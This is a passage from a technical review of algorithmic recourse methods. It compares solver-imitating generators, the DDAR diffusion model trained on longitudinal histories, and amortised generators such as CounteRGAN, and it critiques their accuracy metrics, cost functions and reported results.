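The lowest total is 5, so V is 5 for this person, and starting with either A or C is optimal. Working backwards from acceptance in this way would give V for every state, but the process is large, with about 10³⁰ states for 100 yes/no features. Any other list of actions or set of requirements would define another process of the same kind, which is presumably why Naggita and colleagues speak of a family.

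The process is deterministic because A always moves (1,0,0,0) to (1,1,1,0). A person can therefore receive the whole package on the first day and need no further advice, so a generator can give a policy's entire sequence of decisions as a single prediction. If actions can fail, the person also needs to know what to do after a failure. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) models people who carry out actions imperfectly and looks for a policy that still works despite their mistakes. *SafeAR* also plans for uncertain results. None of the three generators can output "if A fails, try D", and they couldn't learn to do so from the solver's pairs, which contain no failures.

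These generators can be viewed as policies that learn by imitating the optimal choices in the records, without trying out actions themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) trains a policy by trial and error, rating each recommendation by how close it brings the person to a target score and how much effort it takes. That method needs a model that can score every attempt, whereas imitation needs only the recorded pairs.

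### Overpriced packages and failed ones

A generator can be wrong in two ways. It can recommend a valid package that costs more than necessary, as when it recommends B to person (1,1,1,0), who is missing only requirement 4. B fulfils that requirement at a cost of 4, but C would have done so at a cost of 2. It can also recommend an invalid package, as when it recommends C to person (1,1,0,0), who is missing requirements 3 and 4. C costs only 2, half as much as the best package, but requirement 3 is still missing, so the classifier refuses the person again.

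Naggita and colleagues score both mistakes the same. Their accuracy is the share of test people for whom the predicted package exactly matches the solver's, or one minus the subset 0/1 loss. Naggita concedes in the thesis that this is "overly strict" towards packages that work but cost more.

The measure can even rank a worse generator above a better one. A generator that recommends A to everyone in the table is exactly right for three of the seven people, an accuracy of 43%, but the other four are refused again. One that recommends both A and C to everyone is exactly right for only two, an accuracy of 29%, but all seven are accepted. The cost is 5 for each person, compared with an average of 3.57 for the best packages. Most people would prefer the second generator, at least if being refused again is a serious setback.

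An alternative is to report the two kinds of mistake separately. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) does this for a related problem, in which everyone in a subgroup receives the same action. Its method measures the cost and the share of people for whom the action is ineffective, and returns every solution that can't be improved on one without getting worse on the other. If all seven people in the table receive the same advice, there are three such solutions besides doing nothing. Recommending C costs 2 and doesn't work for six people, recommending A costs 3 and doesn't work for four, and recommending both costs 5 and works for everyone. B is excluded because it costs more than A and doesn't work for the same number of people, and D is excluded because it costs more than A and C together.

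With a per-action generator, changing the cut-off is a simple way to move between these options. When every requirement must pass, an extra action can only add cost. Suppose the outputs for person (1,0,0,0) are 0.9, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.1 for actions A to D. A cut-off of 0.5 gives A alone, which fails, and a cut-off of 0.3 gives A and C, which works. Lowering the cut-off therefore turns some failures into successes and raises the cost of some successes. If only exact matches counted, a success with a higher cost than necessary would score no better than a failure.

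Naggita suggests that future work train a generator on all the valid packages for each person, instead of only the lowest-cost one, and judge its recommendations by whether they change the decision and how much more they cost than the best package. This evaluation would suit records of real people better than exact matching does. In the counsellor's file above, D, "A and B" and "A and C" were all successful for the same profile, so there is no reason to count two of them as errors.

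### Catching a failure before anyone acts on it

Somebody who knows the requirements and what each action fulfils can check a recommendation before sending it. *Learning Mixed-Integer Convex Optimization Strategies for Robot Planning and Control* (2020) does the equivalent for robots. Its network scores the strategies in a dictionary, and the program then looks among the highest-scoring ones for one that satisfies the constraints. For person (1,1,0,0), suppose the identifier generator gives C a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and "A and C" 0.2. C fails the check and B passes, so the person gets B, which is the best answer. The check doesn't remove packages that cost more than necessary. If the probabilities of B and "A and C" were swapped, the person would get A and C, at a cost of 5 instead of 4.

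It's also possible to repair a failed package. *Improved Approximations for Hard Graph Problems using Predictions* (2025) presents a method for set cover, the problem behind the all-must-pass example, that starts from noisy predictions about which sets belong in the best solution. It chooses large sets by a majority vote of the predictions, then uses a standard approximate method to cover what it can of the rest with small sets, and again to cover any items that remain. Applied to person (1,1,0,0) and the failed recommendation C, a repair of this kind would add A, the lowest-cost action that fulfils the missing requirement 3. The person would then be accepted at a total cost of 5, one more than necessary.

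Both approaches use information that the identifier generator was meant to do without. An organisation could use the check if it can submit cases to the classifier and knows what the actions do. Repairing also requires the costs, and an organisation that has those as well has everything the solver needs.

### How often the generators are right

Naggita and colleagues report accuracies between 0.92 and 0.99 when every package in the data suits more than 40 people. On the health-survey data with all packages included, accuracy was 0.70, so about 830 of the 2,760 people in the test set did not receive the lowest-cost valid package. Some of them received a valid package with a higher cost, so at least 70% of people received valid recourse, and perhaps many more.

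The health survey is a hard test for its size. It has only 16 features, but every test profile is new to the generator. Its 100 actions can form 166,750 packages of up to three actions, and the generator learns from only 11,039 pairs. Only a small fraction of the packages can be the lowest-cost option for anyone, but we don't know in advance which ones.

On the synthetic data, the identifier generator gets much worse as the number of features grows:

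| Features | Accuracy | People who need one action | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.969 | 33.3% | 63.1% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 0.744 | 1.3% | 97.8% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.354 | none | 45.6% | 54.4% |

One possible explanation is that people need more actions when there are more requirements, and longer packages are harder to predict. A generator that independently picked each action correctly 90% of the time would get 90% of one-action packages right, 81% of two-action packages and 73% of three-action packages.

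But the figures for people who need exactly two actions show that this can't be the whole explanation. With 20 features, 3.1% of all predictions are wrong. Even if all those mistakes concerned people who need two actions, the accuracy for these people would be about 95%. With 50 features, 25.6% of predictions are wrong, and only 2.2% of people need one or three actions. Even if the generator were wrong about every one of those, its accuracy for people who need two actions could be no higher than about 76%. So accuracy fell by at least 19 points between 20 and 50 features for packages of the same length. (These bounds assume that the test people have the same mix of package lengths as the whole dataset, which should be nearly true after a random split.)

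Adding features also makes the nearest person in the training data much less similar, as in the calculation for the baseline, and increases the number of different packages. Each package then has fewer examples, and more of the packages that new people need have none.

### Leaving out the rare packages

On the synthetic data, Naggita and colleagues removed packages shared by 40 people or fewer before splitting the pairs into training and test sets, so neither set includes people with rare packages. Every package in the test set belongs to at least 41 people across the two sets, and about 33 or more of them will normally be in the training data.

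The resulting figures measure how often the generator finds the best package for people whose best package is common. An organisation using a generator would want to know how often it's right about the next person, and nobody can tell beforehand whether that person's best package is common. Suppose common packages are best for 60% of people, and the generator is right about 97% of them. If it recommends only common packages, it's right about 58% of people overall. People whose best package is uncommon would also receive a common one, possibly with a high probability attached, because the training data includes no one like them with a different best package.

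A fairer version of the experiment would filter only the training set. The accuracy would be lower, but it would include the mistakes that filtering causes. The 0.70 on the full health-survey data and the identifier generator's 0.969, 0.744 and 0.354 are closer to this, because they come from unfiltered data.

An organisation can estimate from its own records how likely the next person is to need a package that isn't in them. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) uses a formula for this that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The estimated probability is N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of packages that occur exactly once among N pairs.

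If we remove one of the seven people in the table at random, that person's package is missing from the other six only if nobody else had it. This is true of two people, (1,1,1,0) with C and (1,1,0,0) with B, so the probability is 2/7, or 29%. An identifier generator trained on the other six can't predict the right package for either of these two when that person is removed, so its accuracy on people removed in this way can be at most 71%.

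In a file of 10,000 pairs with 1,500 packages that occur only once, the estimate would be 15%, and the best possible identifier generator would be right about 85% of the time for new people. For a file of about 80,000 pairs, the size of the larger synthetic training sets, the true probability is at most about 3 percentage points above the estimate, with 95% confidence. The filter removes the packages that the formula counts. If a file contains only packages shared by more than 40 people, N₁ is zero, so the estimated probability that a new person will need a package that isn't in the file is also zero.

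### Adding artificial pairs

Naggita and colleagues propose to deal with missing packages by data augmentation, adding artificial pairs to the training set. With 100 features, this raised the identifier generator's accuracy from 0.354 to 0.790. The improvement suggests that much of the earlier difficulty came from a lack of suitable examples, not a weakness of the network.

However, each artificial person needs a correct package, and finding it takes the same information that the solver needs, including the classifier's requirements and the costs. For the artificial person (1,1,0,0), the costs are the only reason to prefer B, at 4, to A and C, at 5. An organisation with only a file of people and identifiers has none of this information, so it can't use the method and is in the same position as the generator with an accuracy of 0.354.

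An organisation that does have the information can already solve the problem for each person, but augmentation is still useful because the extra pairs produce a better generator, which answers faster than the solver.

Someone who knows what the actions do can derive some correct pairs from recorded ones without knowing the costs, by using the intermediate states of the decision process. For example, the lowest-cost package for (1,0,0,0) is A and C, and A moves that person to (1,1,1,0). The lowest-cost package for (1,1,1,0) must then be C, because if another package cost less, the person at (1,0,0,0) could use it after A for a total cost below 5. The derived pair may include a package that is new to the file.

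When the classifier accepts only people who meet every requirement, a file of identifiers can also be extended without any knowledge of the actions. Suppose A is the cheapest package for two people, (1,0,1,1) and (1,1,0,1). The first is missing requirement 2 and the second is missing requirement 3, so A must fulfil both. This means A also works for somebody missing both, (1,0,0,1). Any cheaper package that worked for this person would also work for (1,0,1,1), whose cheapest is A, so there is none. The pair of (1,0,0,1) and A is therefore correct, and can be added without looking up a cost or querying the classifier.

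This gives more examples of packages that already occur at least twice, but it can't supply a missing one. It also assumes the recorded packages have the lowest cost. If the file contains what people actually did, the new pairs are still valid if each action has the same effect on everyone, but their packages may be as far from the lowest cost as the originals.

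## Learning from how people's records change over time

Records of past recourse are hard to obtain, but many organisations record the same people's features year after year. Madaan and Bedathur built a method, Data-Driven Action Recourse (DDAR), that learns from these histories alone, without records of the advice people received or a list of possible actions and how hard each one is. DDAR estimates which changes are common among people in a given position, treats common changes as easier, and looks for the most common change that would lead to a favourable classification.

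### A cost taken from frequency

Let x₀ be a person's present state and x a possible state one year later. Madaan and Bedathur set

cost(x | x₀) ∝ −log p(x | x₀)

where p(x | x₀) is the probability that somebody in state x₀ will be in state x the next year. If 40% of people in an applicant's position make a certain move, its cost is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. A move that 10% make costs 2.30, a certain one costs nothing, and one that nobody ever makes has an infinite cost. The recourse problem becomes

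maximise log p(x | x₀) subject to f(x) = y*

where y* is the answer the person wants. Suppose half the people in her position change nothing, 40% pay off a credit card and 10% move to a better-paid job, and the classifier would accept her after either of those moves. Changing nothing has the lowest cost, 0.69, but the classifier would refuse her again. The solution is to pay off the card.

The cost of a plan lasting several years is the sum of the yearly costs, because probabilities multiply and logarithms add. Two moves of probability 0.4 have a total cost of 1.83, compared with 2.30 for a single move of probability 0.1, so the method can recommend two ordinary years over one unusual one. The cost also depends automatically on the direction of the change. If 30% of people with savings spend them within a year and 5% of people without savings build them up, spending has a cost of 1.20 and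 saving has a cost of 3.00.

Ustun and colleagues required the cost to be zero when nothing changes. In DDAR, making no change has zero cost only if everyone in the applicant's position does the same. If 70% of them get a promotion within the year, the promotion has a cost of 0.36 and staying in the same post has a cost of 1.20.

### Generating next year's state

With a dozen features, there are too many possible states to count the moves between them, so DDAR trains a neural network to imitate the histories. An encoder first converts each value in a yearly row to a whole-number code, rounding amounts such as a bank balance. It then uses a dictionary learned for each column to turn the code into a list of numbers. The encoded row is called z.

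The network is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. Each training example consists of two consecutive years of one person's history. The training program mixes random noise into the second year:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

where ε is the noise and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. The network receives the noisy second year, the clean first year and the step number, and has to recover the clean second year. To produce a new state, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step the network guesses the clean state, and the program moves to a slightly less noisy mixture of that guess and the current state. Madaan and Bedathur use 2,000 steps and a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Starting again from different noise gives a different future, and common futures should come up more often than rare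 ones.

Without guidance, the model would generate a typical next year for the person, and in many cases the classifier would still reject them. DDAR therefore computes the classifier's loss on the partly generated state at every step and shifts the state in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. The loss is −log q, where q is the estimated probability of approval. If the classifier converts a score into a probability with the usual logistic function, the push on the score is proportional to 1 − q. This factor falls from 0.8 when q is 0.2 to 0.05 when q is 0.95, so the push weakens as the state approaches acceptance.

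Guidance makes an accepted state more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The formula specifies the single most likely accepted state, but the program draws a sample instead.

DDAR therefore needs the classifier whenever it generates recourse, and it needs the classifier's gradient as well as its decisions. In the formula, the classifier also takes the noisy encoded state as input, so a lender's ordinary scoring program would need adapting. Madaan and Bedathur describe a simpler method that needs only scores or decisions. It draws several futures from the unguided model, runs the classifier on each and keeps the most likely one that passes. An organisation that can't query the classifier can use neither method. However, the model of people's histories doesn't depend on the classifier, so it can stay the same if the lender changes its rules, whereas the generators trained on solved pairs would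 need new pairs.

One extension, the K-step version, feeds each generated state back in as the present state to produce a plan over K years. Another, the best-of-N version, generates N candidates and keeps the best. Both multiply the computation, so ten candidates for a seven-year plan would take 140,000 denoising steps, compared with a single pass for an ordinary generator.

### The experiments

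All three datasets have wholly or partly invented histories:

- LoanSynth follows imaginary people for 30 years each. A program draws changes of job, education and lifestyle, and works out cash flow, savings and credit score from them. The loan decision depends on the last three.
- GradSynth contains five application rounds per student, with college tier, grades, GRE score (an admissions test), work experience, recommendation letters and quality of the personal statement.
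- AdultIncome++ starts from real census records. Each year, a program draws new values for features such as occupation from tables of transition probabilities, and a model predicts whether income exceeds $50,000.

Madaan and Bedathur compare DDAR with four other methods. Wachter and colleagues use a distance-minimising search, and DiCE searches in a similar way for several different answers at once. SCD, Madaan and Bedathur's earlier method, models which states are plausible but not how people move between them. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) treats the people in a dataset as points, connects those who are alike, and looks for a short route through well-populated areas to somebody the classifier accepts.

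None of the methods received a cost function. Experts wrote one by hand for each dataset, but only for scoring. The recourse rate is the share of test cases for which a method finds an accepted state within a permitted cost, and the area under its curve summarises the rate over a range of permitted costs. The scale of the area depends on that range, so areas are comparable only within a dataset.

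| Method | Mean cost: loans | Mean cost: graduate school | Mean cost: income | Area: loans | Area: graduate school | Area: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDAR | 1.25 | 10.84 | 3.17 | 4.142 | 48.98 | 13.38 |
| SCD | 68.51 | 227.7 | 86.48 | 0.943 | 1.256 | 5.965 |
| FACE | 107.0 | 222.1 | 98.93 | 0.885 | 2.750 | 5.758 |
| DiCE | 79.68 | 88.38 | 49.99 | 0.026 | 5.207 | 4.097 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 76.54 | 87.23 | 51.99 | 0.020 | 5.090 | 4.080 |

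(The running text of the paper gives the loan figures again for the income data. These are from its results table.)

At a permitted cost of 2, DDAR found recourse for 49.5% of the loan cases, while the other methods found it for almost none. At a permitted cost of 20, it found recourse for 51.8% of the graduate-school cases. Considering more candidates helped a great deal: the best-of-N version reached 100% on loans at a cost of 2, against 12% for the next best method. Allowing more time also helped, with a recourse rate of 90% for seven-year plans at a cost of 8. However, wages and lending rules can change over seven years, while the history model and the classifier stay fixed. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) examines recourse that fails because trends shift while the person is still carrying it out.

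### What the loan costs measure

The gap between 1.25 and 68.51 looks enormous, but most of it probably comes from one line of the scoring function. As printed, the loan cost function has four rules:

- Add 100 if the recommended age is not higher than the present age.
- Add 1 for each year of difference in age.
- Add 1 if the lifestyle changes between thrifty, moderate and lavish.
- Add 100 if education falls, according to the comment, although the line of code under it compares lifestyles.

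Nothing else has a cost. A change of race or sex is free, and so is an extra half a million in savings.

The paper gives sample recommendations for a 29-year-old software developer. DDAR's makes her a year older, which has a cost of 1. DiCE's keeps her at 29 and makes her a scientist with more education, which has a cost of 100. FACE's makes her a 42-year-old man of another race with a thrifty lifestyle and 602,000 in the bank. The first three rules give this change a cost of 14.

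In all five printed loan samples, DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues leave age and lifestyle unchanged, so each of their recommendations gets a penalty cost of 100. Raising the age by one year would reduce each cost to 1, the same as for each of DDAR's five recommendations. This change would rarely affect the lending decision, since the simulated lender's rule doesn't use age. The printed code may differ from the code that ran, but average costs of 76.54 and 79.68 are hard to explain unless most recommendations with an unchanged age incurred the penalty.

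DDAR learned from the histories that next year's applicant must be a year older. That requirement is reasonable, but the other methods weren't set up to describe next year's applicant. Lash and Street (2016) had already dealt with this problem in *Realistic risk-mitigating recommendations via inverse classification*. They point out that a method overstates people's chances if it assumes they carry out its advice instantly, so after choosing the changes they update age and other unchangeable features to the next period. Doing the same for the other methods would have made the loan comparison fair.

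The graduate-school cost function is more informative. It assigns a cost of 100 to changing gender, college tier or past grades, changes that the other methods often recommend. DDAR typically recommends improving the personal statement or gaining a year's experience. Still, a short list of fixed features would prevent most of the other methods' mistakes. Poyiadzi and colleagues include a function for such conditions in FACE and call this knowledge "essential", but the comparison deliberately withheld such human knowledge. DDAR's achievement here is that it learned from the histories which features don't change. The graduate-school cost function also assigns no cost to extra recommendation letters, and DDAR advised one student to go from none to six.

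Madaan and Bedathur also use a separate model of the histories to measure how likely each recommended state is, given the person's present state. DDAR is clearly best on all three datasets. This shows that the sampling works, but the result was almost inevitable because DDAR is designed to optimise this likelihood and the other methods don't take it into account.

Another measure scores only how plausible the recommended state is for anybody, and lower scores mean more plausible. FACE is supposed to return records of people in the data, yet on the income data it scores 120.48 and DiCE scores 25.00. Either this version of FACE didn't return real records or the measure rates real people as very implausible.

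### Advice or forecast

The five loan samples for DDAR are easier to judge one by one.

| Present state | Recommended state | Rise in savings | Cash flow in the new year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29, software developer, year 8 | 30, software developer, year 9 | 44,141 | 21,816 |
| 33, bachelor's student | 34, software developer, first year | 19,841 | 28,184 |
| 29, software developer, year 2 | 30, software developer, year 3 | 34,104 | 40,847 |
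| 32, master's student | 33, engineer, first year | 20,358 | 28,184 |
| 35, manager, year 4 | 36, manager, year 5 | 31,643 | 30,283 |

The recommendations are for three of these people to keep their jobs, get a year older and have more savings, and for the other two to finish their studies and start work. This is roughly what would have happened to them without any advice.

In the dataset, savings grow each year by that year's cash flow. The first recommendation is therefore impossible, since the developer would save twice what comes in. Rounding may be the reason, as three of the five recommendations have exactly the same balance, 127,471.26. The guidance may also have pushed the balance up to satisfy the classifier.

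The 49.5% recourse rate should therefore be compared with the share of refused people whom the lender would accept a year later if they carried on as before. Madaan and Bedathur don't report this share, though they could have found it by running the program that generated the histories for another year. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 49.5% comes from good recommendations and how much from waiting. The 90% rate for seven-year plans has the same problem. The passing years alone add at least 7 to the cost of a seven-year plan, so a cost limit of 8 leaves room for only one change of lifestyle.

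*Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (2026) separates how features change on their own from the effects of interventions. Its system, SCARF, also learns from individual histories how features evolve, but it adds a separate list of interventions at each time step and uses a causal model to estimate how they affect the other features. Setting all interventions to zero gives the forecast without intervention. A second network learns to choose interventions within a fixed budget, and once trained it needs only a person's starting features. This separation requires someone to specify which features people can act on and the cost of acting on them. SCARF's histories, too, are synthetic or extended artificially from real credit data, and its experiments measure fairness between groups and the classifier's accuracy, not how many individuals got the decision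 they wanted.

Using histories as evidence of what an action would do requires the same two conditions that Plečko and colleagues need for weighting records. *Intervention-Conditioned Counterfactual Human Digital Twin Generator* (2026), which predicts patients' health under different treatments, requires them at every visit. It also requires a treatment to work the same way whether the patient happened to receive it or a doctor assigned it. The loan histories contain no actions, so the question of whether these conditions hold doesn't arise.

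### Earlier costs taken from data

Madaan and Bedathur's claim that DDAR is the first approach to obtain the costs of actions from data without human supervision is too strong as a general claim. Ustun and colleagues derive percentile costs from the distribution of each feature in the population, and FACE, in its experiments, multiplies the length of each step on its map by −log of the density of people around it. However, FACE's probabilities describe how many people are in a state, not how many move there from the applicant's present one, so they can be high in a region full of doctors that a 40-year-old clerk could not easily reach.

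Nakamura, Kojima and colleagues (2021) came closer in *Health improvement framework for actionable treatment planning using a surrogate Bayesian model*. They used check-ups of 3,132 people in a Japanese health project to estimate the probability of each combination of measurements, then searched for a path of small steps leading to lower blood pressure or a lower risk of kidney disease. They define a path's actionability as the product of the probabilities of the states it passes through, so its negative logarithm is a sum of terms like DDAR's yearly costs. The project examined people annually, but the model uses only the probability of each state, not people's moves between states from one year to the next.

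*Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations* (Asemota and Hooker, 2024) scores a recommended change by its average distance from the most similar changes over time in past records. Suppose four people's savings rose by 2, 4, 9 and 11 thousand, and the score uses the two closest. A recommended rise of 10 thousand scores 1, and a rise of 30 thousand scores 20. The full score covers all features together and weights each by how much it usually changes, so altering a feature that never changes gives a very large distance.

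Asemota and Hooker applied it to hospital records with measurements at admission and four hours later. They used DiCE to explain predictions of acute respiratory failure, and 74% of its counterfactuals had very large distances because they altered such features. Allowing only vital signs to change removed the problem, but DiCE then found counterfactuals for just 120 of the 229 patients.

They also built the score into the search itself, using census data with simulated career changes:

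| Target income | Search | Valid counterfactuals | People with no valid one | Counterfactuals changing a fixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | ordinary | 96% | 0% | 73% |
| $30,000 | with past changes | 90% | 3% | 0% |
| $50,000 | ordinary | 93% | 2% | 84% |
| $50,000 | with past changes | 53% | 22% | 0% |

Staying close to changes that people really make has little downside when the goal is common but a large one when it is rare. The same trade-off should apply to DDAR.

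The score compares a recommended change with everyone's changes, regardless of their starting state. DDAR takes the person's present features into account, which Asemota and Hooker leave to future work. DDAR's novelty is therefore narrower than Madaan and Bedathur claim. It lies in learning a model of next year's state given this year's, and using that model both as the cost and as the source of recommendations.

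### Whether common moves are cheap

The idea that people mostly do what is easy for them has a precise version. Suppose everybody chooses their next state with probability proportional to e^(−c), where c is the cost of getting there. Then

−log p = c + log Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−c) over all the states the person could choose. Z is the same for every option open to one person, so ranking the options by frequency also ranks them by cost, and DDAR picks the right one.

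People also consider the benefits of a move. If a move's probability p is proportional to e^(b − c), where b is its benefit and c its cost, then −log p equals c − b plus a constant. A move with cost 1 and benefit 2 will be 3.3 times as common as one with cost 0.2 and no benefit. For example, many students finish their degrees even though it takes a lot of effort. The cost net of the benefit could still be what an applicant should care about, but b reflects the benefits to other people in her position, which she may not share.

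Z makes it hard to compare costs between people. Someone with two equally likely futures faces a cost of 0.69 for each, and someone with ten faces 2.30, so the person with more options appears to have the harder time. Recording job titles in more detail can also raise costs. If it splits a move of probability 0.4 into ten moves of probability 0.04, the cost of each is 3.22 instead of 0.92, though no job has become harder to get. *Personalized Path Recourse* (Hong and Wang, 2023) identifies the problem in a related setting and compares each probability with the average over all available actions. In its formula, an action of probability 0.3 scores −0.51 when there are two options and +0.45 when there are ten.

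Other objections don't depend on the formula. Some common changes, such as getting older, happen to people without any action on their part. Asemota and Hooker warn that records don't show which changes were intentional, and that nobody should recommend a change merely because it has occurred before.

Some rare changes are easy to make but little known. As with past pairs, a combination of programmes that nobody in the file tried cannot be recommended, because its probability is zero. Other changes are rare because of past discrimination. DDAR conditions on race and sex, among other features, so if few women in the histories became managers, becoming a manager will look hard for a woman who asks for a recommendation.

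Nakamura and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether likely paths are also practical, because they asked specialists to assess the paths. Cardiologists found 42% of the blood-pressure paths informative, and kidney specialists found 52% of the kidney-disease paths informative, but Nakamura and colleagues concede that the share rated practical "was not high". They attribute this to planning without clinical constraints, which suggests that modelling the data alone isn't enough to make advice practical.

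### Copying sequences of actions

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour, seems well suited to histories that contain actions, but few recourse methods use it. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) comes closest. It trains a small network to choose the next action and its size, using a cross-entropy loss that rewards agreement with known good choices. These choices could come from a past dataset of recourse, but in the experiments they come from a tree search over sequences of actions. The network therefore imitates a solver, as Naggita and colleagues' generators do.

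Hong and Wang use imitation for a different purpose, to find a new path that suits a particular person, such as a highway for an experienced driver and quieter roads for a beginner. Their agent learns by trial and error, with rewards for reaching the goal, staying close to the person's original path, and choosing actions that this person would be likely to choose. The last reward needs a model of the person's habits, which could be learned by imitation from their past behaviour, but Hong and Wang assume the model already exists. This reward is similar to DDAR's cost, except that its probabilities describe one person instead of everybody in a similar position.

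*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses real sequences of therapy sessions to find which few changes to the actions already taken would have led to a better result. It doesn't recommend what a patient should do next.

None of these methods uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from logged states, actions and rewards without new trials. According to *SafeAR*, the effects and costs of actions will probably need separate models, because the classifier's training data may not include them. For example, a health classifier's data might include resting heart rate but not exercise. DDAR's histories also omit actions, so they show that a person's savings rose but not whether the person spent less, earned more or inherited money, and only the first two could serve as advice.

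## Generators trained against the classifier's answers

DDAR learns from people's histories and needs the classifier only when it generates recourse, whereas another family of generators needs it mainly during training. The training program generates changes for many people, runs the classifier on each changed person, and adjusts the generator's weights when the result is still a refusal. The trained network then produces recourse for a new person in one or a few passes. Researchers call such methods amortised because they do a large amount of computation once, in training, so that each later recommendation needs little.

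### One objective for everybody

Write g(x) for the state that the generator recommends to a person with features x. Training looks for the weights of g that minimise

(1/N) Σₙ [ λ · miss(f(g(xₙ))) + cost(xₙ, g(xₙ)) + μ · implausibility(g(xₙ)) ]

where N is the number of people in the training data. The penalty miss is large when the classifier refuses the recommended state and small or zero when it accepts. The constants λ and μ set how much a refusal and an unrealistic state matter compared with cost. The formula closely resembles the one that Wachter and colleagues minimise, but their search adjusts one person's new state, while training adjusts weights that have to serve everyone.

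These generators can be trained without recorded recourse. This helps because correct counterfactuals are usually not available to train on, as Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient XAI Techniques*, a survey of fast explanation methods. The objective also discourages the mistake made by the per-action generator that copied the counsellor's file and recommended action A alone, because the penalty applies to any recommendation that fails, however often its parts occur in the records.

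Training requires repeated access to the classifier. If the classifier is differentiable, as a neural network is, the program can work backwards through it to calculate how each of the generator's weights affects the penalty. This doesn't work for a decision tree, because its output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. With a tree, the program can only submit altered profiles and learn from the classifier's outputs.

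Using one λ for everybody also makes people far from approval the most likely to receive advice that falls short. Suppose the boundary is at a score of 0, each unit of change raises the score by one point, the cost is the square of the change, and miss is the amount by which the new score falls short of 0.5. With λ = 4, the best change for somebody 1 point below the boundary is 1.5, which works. For somebody 3 points below, the best change under the formula is 2, which leaves the person refused, because a larger change would add more cost than it saves in penalty. With λ = 7, both people get working advice. The search of Wachter and colleagues can raise λ separately for each person, but a generator uses a single value.

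A network may also fit some people badly. Chuang and colleagues warn that amortised methods may lose quality because they learn a general pattern instead of concentrating on one case.

### Judging realism with a second network

Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2021), in *CounteRGAN*, used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks in competition. A generator produces artificial examples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. In CounteRGAN, the generator takes a person's features x and returns a list of changes G(x), and the discriminator D has to tell real people from changed ones. The two compete over the average of

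log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))) + log(1 − C(x + G(x))) + α‖G(x)‖₁ + β‖G(x)‖₂²

where C is the classifier's probability for the wanted answer. Training the discriminator raises this value and training the generator lowers it. The third term is the penalty for missing the decision, and the last two penalise large changes. The second term measures implausibility, so nobody has to write down what a realistic person looks like. Without the third term the generator would learn to change nothing, since real people already look real.

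A generator that returns changes instead of a whole new person can avoid mode collapse, the failure of producing the same output every time. In a test on turning images of any handwritten digit into a 4, an ordinary adversarial network drew the same 4 every time, while CounteRGAN altered the digit it was given.

Nemirovsky and colleagues compared CounteRGAN with two per-person searches on medical records used to predict diabetes and on arrest records used to predict reoffending:

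| Data | Method | Average rise in score | Size of changes | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | CounteRGAN | 0.33 | 6.91 | 1.5 ms |
| Diabetes | Gradient search (Wachter and colleagues) | 0.15 | 1.64 | 1,196 ms |
| Diabetes | Search guided by typical cases | 0.13 | 1.14 | 3,212 ms |
| Reoffending | CounteRGAN | 0.07 | 0.85 | 1.4 ms |
| Reoffending | Gradient search (Wachter and colleagues) | 0.38 | 2.07 | 1,705 ms |
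| Reoffending | Search guided by typical cases | 0.06 | 0.53 | 3,312 ms |

Nemirovsky and colleagues don't give the share of people whose decision changed, and their averages include people whom the classifier already favoured. On the reoffending data, CounteRGAN was about a thousand times faster than the gradient search, but it raised scores so little that it probably reversed far fewer decisions than the search did. However, the gradient search recommended that one defendant with three prior offences have nine fewer, which is impossible. On the diabetes data, Nemirovsky and colleagues protected features such as age by cancelling any recommended changes to them afterwards, and the remaining changes may no longer be enough to change the prediction.

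The CounteRGAN paper also reports a speedup of five to seven orders of magnitude on a batch of 10,000 digit images, which looks like an arithmetic error. At 4.1 seconds per image, the gradient search needs about 41,000 seconds for the batch, not the 4.1 million reported. CounteRGAN took 45 seconds, so the speedup is about three orders of magnitude.

When the classifier has no usable gradients, Nemirovsky and colleagues drop the third term and weight each real person in the discriminator's training by the classifier's score for them. High-scoring people then have the most influence on what the discriminator learns to classify as real, so the generator moves its recommendations towards them. This version needs scores only for real people, and a lender would already have those scores on file.

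Nemirovsky and colleagues prove that, with a powerful enough generator and no penalty on size, the recommended states end up distributed like the real population weighted by score. This can still leave many recommended states with low scores. Suppose half of all people score 0.9 and half score 0.3. After weighting, a quarter of the recommended states still look like people who score 0.3, and the average score rises only from 0.6 to 0.75. In general, the rise equals the variance of the scores divided by their mean. On the digits, where the classifier scores nearly 1 for a 4 and nearly 0 for anything else, that allows a rise of about 0.9, and they measured 0.85. Scores for people are seldom so clear-cut, and the measured rises were 0.16 on the diabetes data and 0.12 on the reoffending data.

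### Learning from yes or no

Van Looveren and colleagues published another generator in 2021, which takes the wanted class as an extra input, so that one network can serve several goals. It produces a whole batch of counterfactuals in a single pass, but training it requires the classifier's gradients. Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement with a method that learns only from the classifier's predictions. Training repeats five steps:

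1. The program takes a person from the data, picks a wanted class at random and draws random limits on how far each feature may move.
2. The generator, here called the actor, proposes a new state, and the program adds random noise so that it also tries unfamiliar states.
3. The program forces the proposal inside the limits and submits it to the classifier. The reward is 1 if the classifier returns the wanted class and 0 if it doesn't.
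4. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the person, the wanted class, the limits and the proposal.
5. The program adjusts the actor to raise the critic's prediction, with penalties for large changes and for implausible states.

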